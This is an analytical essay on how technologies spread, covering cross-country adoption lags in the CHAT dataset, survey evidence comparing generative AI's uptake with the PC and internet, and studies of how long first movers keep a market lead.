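Joining the yearbooks together took some judgement. Comin and Hobijn treat Russia and the Soviet Union as one country, because most of the territory stayed together, but they treat Czechoslovakia and its successors as separate countries. Danish shipping figures leave out ferries and fishing boats before 1831 and include them afterwards. Both versions exist for 1831, so the compilers used that year to adjust the earlier figures.

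The dataset has many gaps. Comin and Hobijn looked up 15 technologies in 166 countries for *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2008), and only 1,278 of the 2,490 technology-country pairs had more than ten years of data.

CHAT grew out of *HCCTA Data*, a narrower dataset that the same economists released to accompany a 2004 article. HCCTA covered about 25 technologies and only rich countries (15 or 23, depending on the account). A newer collection, Tankwa's *Comprehensive national-level technology adoption dataset (1720-2022)* (2025), covers more technologies and more countries. It combines 32 earlier tracking projects and covers 292 territories. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), researchers at the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended part of CHAT in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* They added electric cars, solar power, wind power and three generations of mobile network,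 for a total of 31 technologies in 139 countries.

### Late arrival and light use

An *adoption lag* is the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a country. *Intensity of use* is how much a country uses the technology once it has arrived.

In the 2014 version of *If Technology has Arrived Everywhere, why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri plot the number of personal computers in the United States and Vietnam relative to the size of each economy. The two curves have much the same shape, but Vietnam's is about 11 years to the right because computers arrived there later. It is also lower by 1.6 on a logarithmic scale, or about fivefold. If the curves keep their shape, Vietnam will still have only about a fifth as many computers for the size of its economy as the United States had 11 years earlier.

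Steam and motor ships show the opposite pattern. Indonesia's curve is 131 years behind Britain's but only about two and a half times lower.

A popular third measure, the *usage lag*, mixes the two. In the handbook chapter *Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Mestieri (2014) give the example of Uruguay, which in 1990 generated as much electricity per person as the United States had in 1949. Its usage lag was therefore 41 years, but electricity didn't necessarily arrive 41 years late, because Uruguay could have had power stations as early as any other country and generated less.

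### Dating an arrival that nobody recorded

Yearbooks rarely start counting a technology in its first year, so researchers have to infer the date of arrival from the shape of the later data. Leaving out adjustments for national income and wages, the equation is

log of use = a + bt + c × ln(t − T)

Here t is the current year and T is the year of arrival, so the adoption lag is T minus the year of invention. The constant a sets the height of the curve, from which the researchers calculate intensity of use. The constants b and c set its long-run trend and how sharply it bends.

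The last term adds roughly c/(t − T) to the yearly growth rate, which is large just after the technology arrives and shrinks as the years pass. Suppose c is 1 and a country's records begin in 1950. If use in 1950 was growing 5 percentage points faster than the trend, the technology had been there for about 20 years. If the extra growth had fallen to 2.5 points by 1970, the technology had been there for about 40 years by then. Both figures imply that the technology arrived around 1930, two decades before the records begin.

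Comin and Hobijn estimated b and c from American data, which they considered the most reliable, and applied them everywhere else. For steam and motor ships, this gives arrival dates of 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. These dates best fit a smooth curve, and steamships might have reached a country's ports much earlier. The Japanese date is particularly doubtful. The curve explains only 14% of the variation in Japan's figures, because the Second World War destroyed almost the whole merchant fleet.

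The method depends on the curve bending in the same way in every country. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in the later version of *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, tested this by letting each country have its own bend. In 94% of cases the difference from the common bend was not statistically significant. This is reassuring, though noisy data seldom show significant differences even where real ones exist. The lags estimated with and without a common bend were also closely correlated.

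A bigger worry is that researchers have to discard many of their estimates. If the records start too late, the curve has already straightened and the date of arrival can't be estimated precisely. In some African countries, civil war or decolonisation bent the curve the wrong way. Comin and Hobijn rejected any estimate that was very imprecise or that put a technology's arrival more than ten years before its invention, and kept 65% of their cases. Comin and Mestieri also kept 65%, and Fink and colleagues kept 57%. The missing cases are unlikely to be typical, since poor countries tend to have the patchiest records. Comin and Hobijn suspect that the gaps make lags in poor countries look shorter than they were.

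### Shorter lags and wider gaps in use

The published version of the lag study, *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010), reports that countries adopted technologies 45 years after their invention on average. The 2008 draft reports an average of 47 years, a median of 35 and a standard deviation of 39, so the average is a poor guide to any single case. In the draft, differences between technologies accounted for 54% of the variation and differences between countries for 18%, so knowing the technology helps more in estimating a lag than knowing the country. Most of the remaining variation was unexplained or could not be assigned to either.

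The lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country has also become shorter. In the draft, the lag was about 4.3 years shorter for a technology invented ten years later than another. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it began long before computers.

The order in which countries adopt technologies can change too. Comin and Hobijn found that Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan often adopted technologies invented before 1950 later than sub-Saharan Africa did, but adopted newer ones about as quickly as the rich countries of the OECD.

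Comin and Mestieri then asked whether poor countries were catching up in general. They studied 25 technologies in 139 countries and compared 17 rich "Western" countries, a group that includes Japan, with the rest. Their fitted trends imply these values for technologies invented in three different years:

| Year of invention | Typical lag, Western countries | Typical lag, other countries | Intensity in other countries (Western average = 100%) |
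|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 55% |
| 1900 | 20 years | 34 years | 37% |
| 1980 | 11 years | 14 years | 25% |

The difference in lags shrank from 42 years to less than four, while the difference in intensity grew. The percentages are model estimates that already allow for income and wages, so 25% doesn't mean a quarter as many machines. The trend is also loose, because the year of invention explains only 11% of the variation in intensity outside the West.

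The paper's introduction gives the average intensity in non-Western countries as 47% of the Western level. However, that average seems to include the Western countries, which are at 100% by definition. Leaving them out lowers it to about 36%.

Adoption lags and intensity of use may have made countries unequal at different times. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of other countries in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. When Comin and Mestieri put their estimates into a model of economic growth, differences in how technology spread reproduced about three-quarters of that widening. In the model, late arrival mattered most in the nineteenth century and light use in the twentieth. The simulation shows that these differences could explain most of the widening, but it can't show why use was so light.

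An earlier result seems to point the other way. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) found that countries' levels of use for a typical technology had been converging by about 4% a year, and three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. Both results can be true, because the 4% tracks a single technology over time, and some of that convergence is late adopters starting to use it. The widening gap appears when we compare technologies by the difference between countries that remains after each has had time to spread.

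### Why many of the curves are not S-shaped

Textbooks usually draw the spread of a technology as an S-shaped curve that starts slowly, speeds up and levels off. The standard formula is the logistic curve:

L = δ₁ / (1 + e^−(δ₂ + δ₃t))

δ₁ is the ceiling, δ₂ moves the curve earlier or later, and δ₃ is the speed. This curve suits a measure such as the share of farmers who plant hybrid corn, which can't go above 100%. A count of machines has no such limit, since a family that buys a second car raises the number of cars without changing the share of families that own one.

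Comin and colleagues concluded that technologies do not follow the logistic curve once intensity is part of the measure. Comin and Mestieri report the tally, which used an early version of CHAT with 115 technologies and 5,678 technology–country pairs. The researchers set aside 1,291 pairs whose data covered only the late, nearly straight part of the curve, and 466 in which the technology was dying out. The logistic curve failed in 53% of the remaining 3,921, for four reasons:

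| Reason for failure | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The technology has a rising ceiling | 1,098 |
| Use fell although the technology was not obsolete | 454 |
| The curve gives an unrealistically late start | 336 |
| The curve gives a start before the invention | 202 |

In Tanzania, for example, the number of cars per person fell because the population grew faster than the number of cars.

More than half of the failures are in the first row. The researchers ruled out whole technologies there, including cars, televisions and personal computers, because a logistic curve needs a fixed ceiling. The other three reasons account for about a quarter of the 3,921 pairs. The result therefore partly reflects the limits of the logistic curve, and it doesn't contradict the older studies, which measured the share of people who had adopted something. But forecasters who fit an S-curve to a count of machines and treat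 the top as saturation may call the end of growth too early.

### What the yearbooks left out

Comin and Mestieri chose 25 technologies that had good data from both rich and poor countries. No failed invention could have such data, so it is hard to accept their assumption that the 25 are representative of everything invented over the period. CHAT can therefore suggest how long successful technologies take to spread, but not how likely a new one is to succeed.

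The entries also differ in breadth. CHAT treats electricity as one technology, but ships account for ten of its 19 transport series. Sail, steam and motor vessels are counted separately, and each is measured by both number and tonnage. Health care has 44 of the 104 entries, including the percentage of tonsil operations done without a hospital stay. Comin and Mestieri use a shorter list that avoids most of this duplication, but they weight each technology equally, so liver transplants in 19 countries count as much as electricity in 75.

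Choosing an invention date ten years later makes every lag ten years shorter. Fink and colleagues date the electric car to a General Motors prototype of 1973 and find an average lag of 37 years. If they had chosen a car from the 1990s, the same sales would have given an average lag of less than 20 years. In Comin and Mestieri's data, a tenth of the lags for postal services are negative by five years or more, presumably because people were posting letters long before the official invention date of 1840.

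The end date causes a less obvious problem. CHAT dates the internet to 1983 and stops in 2003, so no country can have an internet lag of more than 20 years, whereas a steamship lag can exceed 200. Countries that adopt a recent technology very late are missing from the average. Their absence makes recent lags look shorter and narrows the measured difference between rich and poor countries.

This objection only slightly weakens the evidence that lags have shortened overall, because the trend already appears among technologies invented before 1950, which had at least half a century to spread. The convergence between rich and poor countries is less certain. Fink and colleagues still find it among technologies invented before 1990, with lags in developing economies falling by 0.97% for each later year of invention, compared with 0.57% in advanced economies, but that group includes the internet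 and the personal computer.

The finding that the gap in intensity is widening depends more on which technologies are in the sample. Among technologies invented before 1990, Fink and colleagues find that relative intensity in developing economies fell by 0.29% for each later year of invention, compared with 0.50% in the earlier study. When they include the three mobile networks, the trend disappears. They suggest that digital technologies may be closing the gap, and they estimate the intensity of 4G in developing economies at 135% of the level in advanced economies. But the mobile figures count people who live within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. The estimates for the oldest network, 2G, also use only 23 of the 110 countries with data. The older divergence looks real, though smaller than first reported, but these figures can't show whether it has ended.

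CHAT has no entry for software. The closest are computers, internet users, cash machines and card payments, and most of the other entries are things that someone has to build and ship. Software costs little to copy and can reach a new country in a day, so the historical lags are a weak guide to how soon AI will reach a country. The difference between arrival and use is more relevant, because a country can have AI users within days of a launch and still do very little of its work with AI.

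## Whether AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies

People who believe that AI is spreading faster than any earlier technology often cite how long different services took to reach 100 million users. In early 2023, analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT reached that number two months after launch, compared with about nine months for TikTok and two and a half years for Instagram. Some versions of this comparison add the telephone, at 75 years.

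### The race to 100 million users

Every entry on the chart reached 100 million users, so the chart can't show how fast a typical new technology spreads. The recent entries are also free and run on devices people already own, whereas households had to pay for a telephone line. And 100 million is a smaller share of the market than it used to be. About two billion people were online when Instagram launched in 2010, so it had to reach 5% of them. By the end of 2022 more than five billion were online, so ChatGPT had to reach less than 2%.

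Comparisons of adoption speed also depend on the start date chosen for each technology. A chart from the research firm eMarketer, reprinted in *Building Trust* (2024), counts Americans who use a technology at least once a month. It starts smartphones with the iPhone in June 2007, tablets with the iPad in April 2010 and generative AI with ChatGPT in November 2022. This leaves out the slow early years of smartphones and generative AI. People had been buying smartphones for years before the iPhone, and OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3, an ancestor of ChatGPT, since 2020.

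Meta's social network Threads broke ChatGPT's record in July 2023, when it reached 100 million sign-ups in five days. It grew so quickly because anyone with an Instagram account could join in a few taps. By this measure Threads spread about twelve times as fast as ChatGPT, but hardly anyone would call it the more important technology.

### The same question, forty years apart

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, made a much better comparison by reusing an old survey question. In October 1984, the US government's Current Population Survey asked workers whether they used a computer for their job. In August and November 2024, the economists asked Americans aged 18 to 64 whether they used generative AI for their job, in almost the same words. They received more than 10,000 responses.

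Their respondents came from an online panel, which might attract people who like technology. To check for this, the economists asked the questions in a second online survey and got nearly the same share of users (40.7% against 39.6%). They also compared their results with a Pew Research Center survey that sampled postal addresses and included people without internet access. Pew found that 27% of adults under 65 had used ChatGPT by February 2024, and the economists found 29% six to nine months later.

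Use of generative AI at work was about level with early use of the computer. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, 27% of workers used generative AI at work, and three years after the launch of the IBM PC, 25% used a computer there. Outside work, use was 34% for generative AI and 5% for the computer. The economists could compare AI with the internet only on overall use, which was about 40% for AI after two years. Internet use was 20% after two years and 60% after seven.

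The final version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, published in 2026, raises its estimates for late 2024. Overall use goes from about 40% to 45%, and the paper now describes adoption at work as "faster than" that of the PC instead of "as fast as" it. Since a revision changed this comparison, the lead at work in 2024 was too small to be strong evidence that AI is spreading faster.

In early 2026, 43% of workers used AI, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026). ChatGPT was then about as old as the IBM PC was in October 1984, when 25% of workers used a computer.

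In the newest survey from Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which the same economists help to run, 40.5% of workers used generative AI at work in August 2026, down from 45.2% in the previous quarter. Overall use fell by only one point, to 60.8%. Each survey has about 4,500 respondents, roughly 3,200 of them in work, so the fall at work is nearly four times the standard error for simple random samples. The series shows no such dip in August 2024 or August 2025. Some workers may have stopped using it, or a different mix of people may have answered, and one quarter's data isn't enough to tell which.

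### Firms, employees and countries

Official figures for businesses look much lower. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports, from a nationally representative survey, that between 17% and 20% of firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. TechInformed, reporting on research at the Bureau of Economic Analysis, puts the share for the second quarter at just over 21%. It also reports that firms became better at predicting their own adoption. In late 2023 they expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%. Two years later their forecast was almost exactly right.

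The long-run trend in this survey is hard to read because the question changed. According to a Federal Reserve staff note (2026), the survey asked about AI used in "producing goods or services" until November 2025 and now asks about AI used in any business function. A firm whose accountants use a chatbot might have answered no to the first question and yes to the second.

Most of the gap between firms and workers comes from the unit of analysis.

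| What the survey counts | Share |
|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 18% |
| The same firms, weighted by employment | 32% |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Labour force at firms that have adopted AI, from a survey of executives | 78% |

The first two figures are from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), and the others are from TechInformed's summary of the Federal Reserve note. Without weighting, every firm counts equally regardless of size. Large firms use AI more, so weighting by employment nearly doubles the figure. The 78% includes everyone who works at an adopting firm, even people who never use AI.

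The second and third rows suggest that many workers use AI without their firm reporting it. Even if every employee of the reporting firms used AI, they would make up only 32% of workers, so at least a fifth of the people who use AI at work must be employed elsewhere. Some of them work for the government, which a business survey leaves out. Others probably use a chatbot that management hasn't approved. Bick and colleagues quote the head of the cloud-storage company Box, who remembers employees bringing in his product the same way in the early 2010s.

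Measuring adoption by payments gives yet another result. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), a FRED Blog post from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product by September 2026. The data appear to come from Ramp, a corporate-card company whose customers are probably keener on new software than the average firm.

Microsoft has the broadest cross-country measurements of AI use. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 17.8% of the world's working-age population used AI in the first quarter of 2026, up from 16.3% in the previous quarter. The next edition, published in September, put the share at 18.8% for the second quarter, with 28.8% in the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).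 The share was 64.3% in Singapore and 33.0% in the United States.

The American figure is little more than half of what Bick and colleagues found in the same quarter, perhaps partly because Microsoft counts only certain websites and apps. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) notes that the measure leaves out AI features inside other software, and that the estimates for Russia, Iran and parts of China are especially uncertain. Microsoft's figures are more useful for comparing countries than for comparing AI with the PC.

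Anthropic's Economic Index classifies conversations with the company's model, Claude. The June 2026 edition (Anthropic, 2026) tracks these conversations hour by hour and adds a survey of users. The index covers only one company's customers, so it can show what they do with AI but not what share of the public uses it. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) also warn that studies based on chat logs assign too many conversations to generic activities common to many occupations.

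### Moving the clock

The comparison with the PC depends on the starting date chosen for each technology. Bick and colleagues counted from the first mass-market product, and they mention that they chose the dates partly by asking ChatGPT. The table shows how long each technology took to reach a quarter of American workers, counted from three different starting dates. Computers reached that share in 1984, and generative AI reached it by 2024.

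| Clock starts at | Computer | Generative AI | Years, computer | Years, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | 1973, Xerox Alto | 2017, the transformer | 11 | 7 |
| First sale | 1977, Apple II and two rivals | 2020, access to GPT-3 | 7 | 4 |
| Mass launch | 1981, IBM PC | 2022, ChatGPT | 3 | 2 |

The Alto was an experimental personal computer, and the transformer is the neural-network design behind today's language models. Using either to date an invention is debatable, and hobbyists could buy computer kits before 1977. But AI is ahead in every row, and moving the dates by a year or two would not reverse the first two rows.

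The ranking reverses when the two technologies are timed from different stages of development. Counting AI from the transformer and the computer from the IBM PC gives seven years for AI and three for the computer, which makes the computer faster. Published comparisons tend to mix the stages in AI's favour. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) contrasts the rapid uptake of generative AI with robotics, which had reached only 45% of American manufacturing workers 50 years after its first major advances. The first major advances in neural networks came in the 1950s, so AI has taken more than 60 years when counted the same way.

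The 1984 figure also overstates PC use, which makes AI's spread look slower by comparison. The question was about computers in general, so a clerk at a terminal connected to a mainframe would have said yes. The 25% therefore includes people who used only mainframes, which American firms had been buying since the 1950s.

### Counting the hours

Changing how use is measured affects the comparison more than changing how time is counted. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives the share of workers who used AI in the past week and the share of all work hours in which they used it. The table compares those figures for the second quarter of 2026 with computer use in October 1984, when the computer was about as old as AI was in 2026.

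| Measure of use at work | Generative AI, 2026 | Computer, 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| Any use | 45% of workers | 25% of workers |
| Use in the past week | 39% of workers | Unknown, but at most 25% |
| Hours of use | 6.3% of work hours | Unknown |

AI is well ahead of computers in any use and in weekly use. The comparison by hours depends on how long workers spent on computers, which the 1984 survey didn't measure. If a quarter of workers used computers for ten hours of a 40-hour week, computers would have accounted for 6.25% of all work hours, level with AI now. At twenty hours a week, their share would have been about twice AI's.

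Ten hours a week is not much for the people who first had computers at work. Bick and colleagues found that women used computers at work more than men did in 1984, because so many secretaries and administrative workers had them. Someone typing letters or entering data could easily have spent half the week on a computer. Computers were therefore quite possibly ahead of AI in hours of use, though these surveys can't show it. The lower reading for August 2026, 5.3% of work hours, would reduce the break-even point to about eight and a half hours a week.

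### Phones and networks already in place

Earlier technologies helped AI a great deal in spreading quickly at first. To try a computer at home in the 1980s, a household had to buy an expensive machine, and to get online in the 1990s, it needed a modem and a subscription. ChatGPT ran in a browser and was free to try, and by 2022, 97% of Americans aged 18 to 64 lived in a home with internet access. AI can also be added to programs that people already use. In 2024, 14% of the economists' respondents had used a product such as Microsoft Copilot in existing software.

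If AI is spreading faster because it costs people little, its lead should be largest where they had to pay for the older technology themselves. The 2024 figures fit this. AI was almost seven times as common at home as the computer had been, while the two were almost equally common at work, where the employer usually paid for the computer. Cost can't be the whole explanation, however, because AI has since taken a large lead at work too.

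Because AI builds on so much earlier technology, it belongs to two reference classes. It reaches people the way other online services do, and a fast launch is not unusual among those, as Threads showed. But people expect it to bring changes like those brought by electricity and the computer. The claim that AI is the fastest-spreading general technology compares the speed of an online service with the speed at which technologies like electricity and the computer spread.

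People have to build habits, rules and trust again for each new technology. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Equitable Growth, 2026), Bick, Blandin and Deming's summary of their study of tasks, compares actual use with predictions of how much AI could help in each job. For medical secretaries, who handle private records, the prediction was 61% and actual use was 17%. Workers reported not using AI to drive trucks or take specimens from patients. But laundry and dry-cleaning workers used AI about twice as much as predicted (49%), so caution and physical work don't always prevent its use.

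### Fast access, slow use

Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* makes one of the more careful arguments that AI is spreading at record speed. It starts from a chart of American households adopting technologies from electricity to the internet. Adoption times had been getting shorter, much as adoption lags did in the CHAT data. Epoch AI extended the trend to 2022, which gave a typical adoption time of about ten years. Yet a tenth of Americans were using ChatGPT every week within two years, and about six months later the share was 30%.

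The first of those figures is well supported. Bick and colleagues found that 19% of adults under 65 used ChatGPT weekly in late 2024, which is about 12% of the whole population. The tripling in six months is harder to believe. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) shows use of any generative AI rising only from 46% to 52% between late 2024 and the second quarter of 2025, so Epoch AI may have combined two sources that don't quite match. The household chart also consists mostly of famous consumer electronics, so it includes no failures. But leaving out slow and failed technologies makes the older ones look faster, and AI still spread faster than those on the chart.

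The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) calls the speed of AI's adoption "unprecedented". It notes that 40% of American employees used AI at work, twice the share two years earlier, while the PC took 20 years from 1981 to reach most homes. Households had to buy a PC, while employees can use AI through a free website, so the comparison largely reflects a difference in price.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the opposite view in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, drawing on earlier technological revolutions, when adoption was slow and uncertain. O'Reilly restates their argument with approval, saying that adoption sets the pace of change, and that economic, social and infrastructure limits slow adoption however quickly inventors work. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people got access to AI almost instantly. According to daily.dev's summary of their follow-up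 guide, however, "meaningful integration" takes time.

In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan divides the development and spread of a technology into invention, innovation, early adoption and adaptation. Surveys of users measure early adoption. Adaptation, when people reorganise their work around the technology, should show up in economic statistics. He contrasts the headline that 40% of American adults use generative AI with an estimate that it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

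That estimate is now out of date, since the share of hours has passed 5%, but the study of tasks supports his general point. The researchers showed nearly 14,000 workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which they did and which AI regularly helped with. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI. But among the workers who did a given task, the share using AI for it exceeded half for fewer than 3% of tasks and reached 70% for none. Bick and colleagues call this "widespread but shallow".

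People who think AI is spreading fast can reply that shallow use is getting deeper. The share of work hours with AI rose from 4.1% to 6.3% between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Workers with at least six months' experience also use AI for more of their tasks, so the millions who started recently may well follow them. (Keener workers may simply have started earlier, which would produce the same pattern.)

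But the growth in hours came mostly from new users. Dividing the share of hours by the share of workers shows that the average user spent about 12% of their working time using AI in 2024 and 14% in the second quarter of 2026, or roughly five hours a week and then five and a half. The number of users can't keep growing this fast for long, because 45% of workers already use AI, so the next few years should show whether each person uses it for more hours.

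Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis would be easier to test if it included a number, such as a date by which AI will assist a quarter of work hours. Past technologies spread at such different speeds that almost any pace of adoption could be called normal. The share of work hours assisted by AI will reach a quarter in about 15 years if it keeps gaining as many percentage points a year as it did up to the second quarter of 2026, or in fewer than six if it keeps growing by the same percentage each year. The first forecast seems to fit the pattern of earlier technologies, while the second seems too fast. Including the single weak reading from August 2026 lengthens the forecasts to about 33 and 12 years, respectively.

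## How long firms keep a technological lead

People who argue about how long the first seller of a new technology stays ahead often mix up three durations. A firm's *monopoly* is the time before its first competitor enters the market. Its *market leadership* is the time it has the largest share of sales, which can last decades even if the monopoly ends within a year. Its *survival* is the time it stays in the market.

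### The pioneers that nobody surveyed

In the 1980s, the belief that pioneers keep an advantage rested mainly on two databases, PIMS (Profit Impact of Market Strategies) and ASSESSOR. In PIMS, pioneers had about 30% of their markets, early followers 19% and late entrants 13%, according to MIT Sloan Management Review. ASSESSOR gave similar estimates. Both databases covered only firms that were still in business. The researchers who used ASSESSOR wrote that they knew of no pioneer in their categories that had failed after a rival arrived.

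To include pioneers that had failed, Golder and Tellis pieced together the history of 50 product categories from 450 articles and 125 books. They defined a pioneer as the first firm to sell in a new category, whether or not it invented the product. Some categories, such as soap and tea, were too old for them to identify a pioneer, but they could name one in 36. Seventeen of these pioneers, or 47%, had failed, meaning that they no longer sold the product under their original brand name. On average, pioneers had 10% of their markets in 1990.

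The surviving pioneers had an average of 19%. The failures, which had no sales, explain the whole difference between 19% and 10%:

(19 survivors × 19% + 17 failures × 0%) ÷ 36 = 10%

Including the failures therefore accounts for 9 of the 20 percentage points between the old estimate and the new one. The other 11 points are the difference between the surviving pioneers in this study and those in the databases, so they need another explanation.

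Golder and Tellis suspect that the databases list the wrong firms as pioneers. They also identified each category's *early leader*, the firm with the largest share when the market began to grow. Early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers and had 28% of their markets, almost the same share as pioneers have in PIMS. An employee of a firm that had long led its market might well have assumed that it was also the first to enter.

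Golder and Tellis found that only 8% of the early leaders had failed and 53% were still leading. They suggest that firms consider letting others explore a market and then entering with large resources. But an early leader is by definition a firm that has already beaten its rivals, so this comparison selects on the outcome. Testing the advice would require counting all the firms that waited, including those that lost.

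### What famous pioneers do to the average

The results from the first 17 categories were so surprising that Golder and Tellis added two more samples, both chosen in ways that should favour pioneers. One has 12 categories from the 1923 brand list, and the other has seven with a widely recognised pioneer, such as Xerox or Polaroid.

| Sample | Categories | Pioneers that failed | Pioneers' average share | Pioneers still leading |
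|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent consumer goods | 17 | 53% | 6% | 6% |
| From the 1923 list | 12 | 50% | 10% | 8% |
| Famous pioneers | 7 | 29% | 21% | 29% |
| All | 36 | 47% | 10% | 11% |

A researcher who studied only the famous cases would have estimated pioneers' market share at about twice the figure for all 36 categories. The difference in failure rates is less certain, because it is based on only seven famous cases, two of which were failures. A random draw of seven of the 36 categories would include two or fewer failures about a quarter of the time.

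Some famous pioneers were not first. 3M was selling copiers nine years before Xerox, and Dubroni was selling instant photography in 1864, 83 years before Polaroid.

Pioneers failed in 12 of the 18 categories of durable goods, such as video recorders and microwave ovens, but in five of the 18 categories of non-durable goods. Golder and Tellis attribute the difference to faster technological change in durable goods. If they are right, the failure rate for durable goods is more relevant to a new technology.

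The 47% failure rate is probably too low. The study covers only well-established categories, so it leaves out pioneers whose products never found a market. It could also have missed firms that entered before the recorded pioneer and disappeared without leaving evidence. In a MarketingProfs article, Tellis and Golder describe a later study of 66 markets, in which they again found that pioneers mostly fail.

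In *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, Lieberman and Montgomery object that Xerox was not counted as a pioneer. They consider it the pioneer of plain-paper copying and think copiers in general are too broad a category. They have no obvious wish to defend pioneers, since UCLA Anderson Review's *How first mover advantage once unquestioned lost its grip* calls Lieberman arguably the field's loudest sceptic. But Golder and Tellis had already given a good reason to avoid narrow categories, which is that every market leader is the pioneer of something if the category is narrow enough. In any case, counting Xerox would only raise the number of pioneers still leading from four of the 36 to five, or 14%.

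### A trade directory that favours pioneers

In 2002, the marketing researchers Robinson and Min reached a more favourable conclusion about pioneers. They drew their sample from the *Thomas Register of American Manufacturers*, a buying guide so detailed that its 1999 edition lists 128 types of light. They compared editions and found 167 new markets for industrial goods that opened between the 1960s and the 1980s and had a single first entrant. They tracked these pioneers and the 267 firms that entered soonest after them.

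After five years, 87% of the pioneers and 70% of the early followers were still in the market. After ten years, the figures were 66% and 48%.

Part of this advantage came from the years in which the pioneer had no competition. When Robinson and Min measured survival from the year the first rival arrived, the gap in ten-year survival shrank from 18 percentage points to seven. The smaller gap was statistically significant only after they adjusted for differences between firms and industries. The calculation also leaves out 13 pioneers that left the market before any rival appeared, which raises the pioneers' measured survival rate.

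The two studies agree fairly well on how often pioneers survive. Golder and Tellis found that 53% were still selling, in some cases more than a century after they started, and Robinson and Min found that 66% lasted ten years. Their conclusions differ because they compare pioneers with different firms. Golder and Tellis used early leaders, almost all of which survived. Robinson and Min used early followers, whether or not they succeeded, and more than half of those were gone within ten years.

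The definition of a pioneer also affects the failure rate, because small firms fail more often and each study set a different minimum scale.

| Study | Where a firm had to sell to count | Pioneers that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Golder and Tellis | Anywhere, including a single city | 47% to date |
| Robinson and Min | A region or the whole country | 34% within ten years |
| ASSESSOR | The whole country | None known |

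The ASSESSOR study named Miller Lite as the first entrant in light beer, but Trommer's Red Letter had gone on sale in Brooklyn 14 years earlier. A rule that requires national sales excludes failed local brands like Red Letter, so a successful later brand like Miller Lite is counted as the pioneer.

Robinson and Min's sample also has a survivorship filter. Every market in it lasted at least ten years and attracted a second firm within ten years of the first, so it leaves out pioneers whose product nobody else thought worth making. Its narrow categories also include many minor new products, such as a new type of airport light, whose first maker faces much less uncertainty than the first maker of a computer.

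*Order of market entry and survival risk*, a doctoral dissertation supervised by Robinson, analyzes incremental innovations and really new products separately. In markets for incremental innovations, 184 pioneers survived significantly more often than 298 early followers. In markets for really new products, 55 pioneers did not survive significantly more often than 101 early followers. The second comparison is small enough that a gap of less than about 16 percentage points would not be statistically significant in a simple test. It is still a good reason to doubt that Robinson and Min's result applies to radical technologies.

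*Network effects* make a product more valuable as more people use it. *First in, First out* (2004) found that stronger network effects went with longer survival for pioneers of radical or technologically intense products. Lieberman and Montgomery report that across all 45 office products and consumer durables in the study, stronger network effects went with shorter survival for pioneers.

It is also hard to tell whether being first causes success. Lieberman and Montgomery point out that a firm may succeed because of the same skills that allowed it to enter first. Golder and Tellis cite an analysis of consumer goods in which pioneers' market-share advantage disappeared after adjustment for product quality, price, advertising and other factors. Being first may still help, since a head start may be what allows a firm to make a better product.

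### From 33 years alone to three

In *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, Agarwal and Gort (2001) measured how long the first seller of a new product had the market to itself. Across 46 major product innovations, the average time before competitors entered fell from almost 33 years at the turn of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for innovations introduced between 1967 and 1986.

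They attribute most of the fall to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms, which reduced the first firm's cost advantage. Growing markets also made it easier for competitors to enter. Knowledge can leak quickly. In studies by Edwin Mansfield that Lieberman and Montgomery cite, rivals had copied 60% of patented innovations within four years, for about 65% of what the original firm had spent.

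Each period's average rests on few cases, since only 46 innovations are divided between several periods, and a list of major innovations probably excludes products that nobody wanted to copy. As with the adoption lags in CHAT, recent innovations have also had less time to show a long wait before competitors arrived. This could shorten the recent average somewhat, but could hardly reduce it to 3.4 years if most firms still had decades without competitors. Robinson and Min found a similar delay, typically three years before the early followers arrived, though they excluded markets where it took more than ten.

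A firm can keep its lead after a competitor ends its monopoly. In mainframe computers, however, Remington Rand lost both within a few years. It made the first sale in 1951, IBM entered in 1953, and IBM dominated the market by 1955.

### How long leaders stay on top

Golder and Tellis measured how long pioneers led their markets in the 16 categories that began after the Second World War. The median lead was five years and the mean was 12. The median is a better guide to the typical lead because a few very long ones raise the mean. RCA, for example, launched colour television in 1954 and was still the top seller at the time of the study. If it led throughout, it accounts for about 36 of the group's roughly 190 years of leadership. The leads include the years when pioneers had no competitors and often very few customers.

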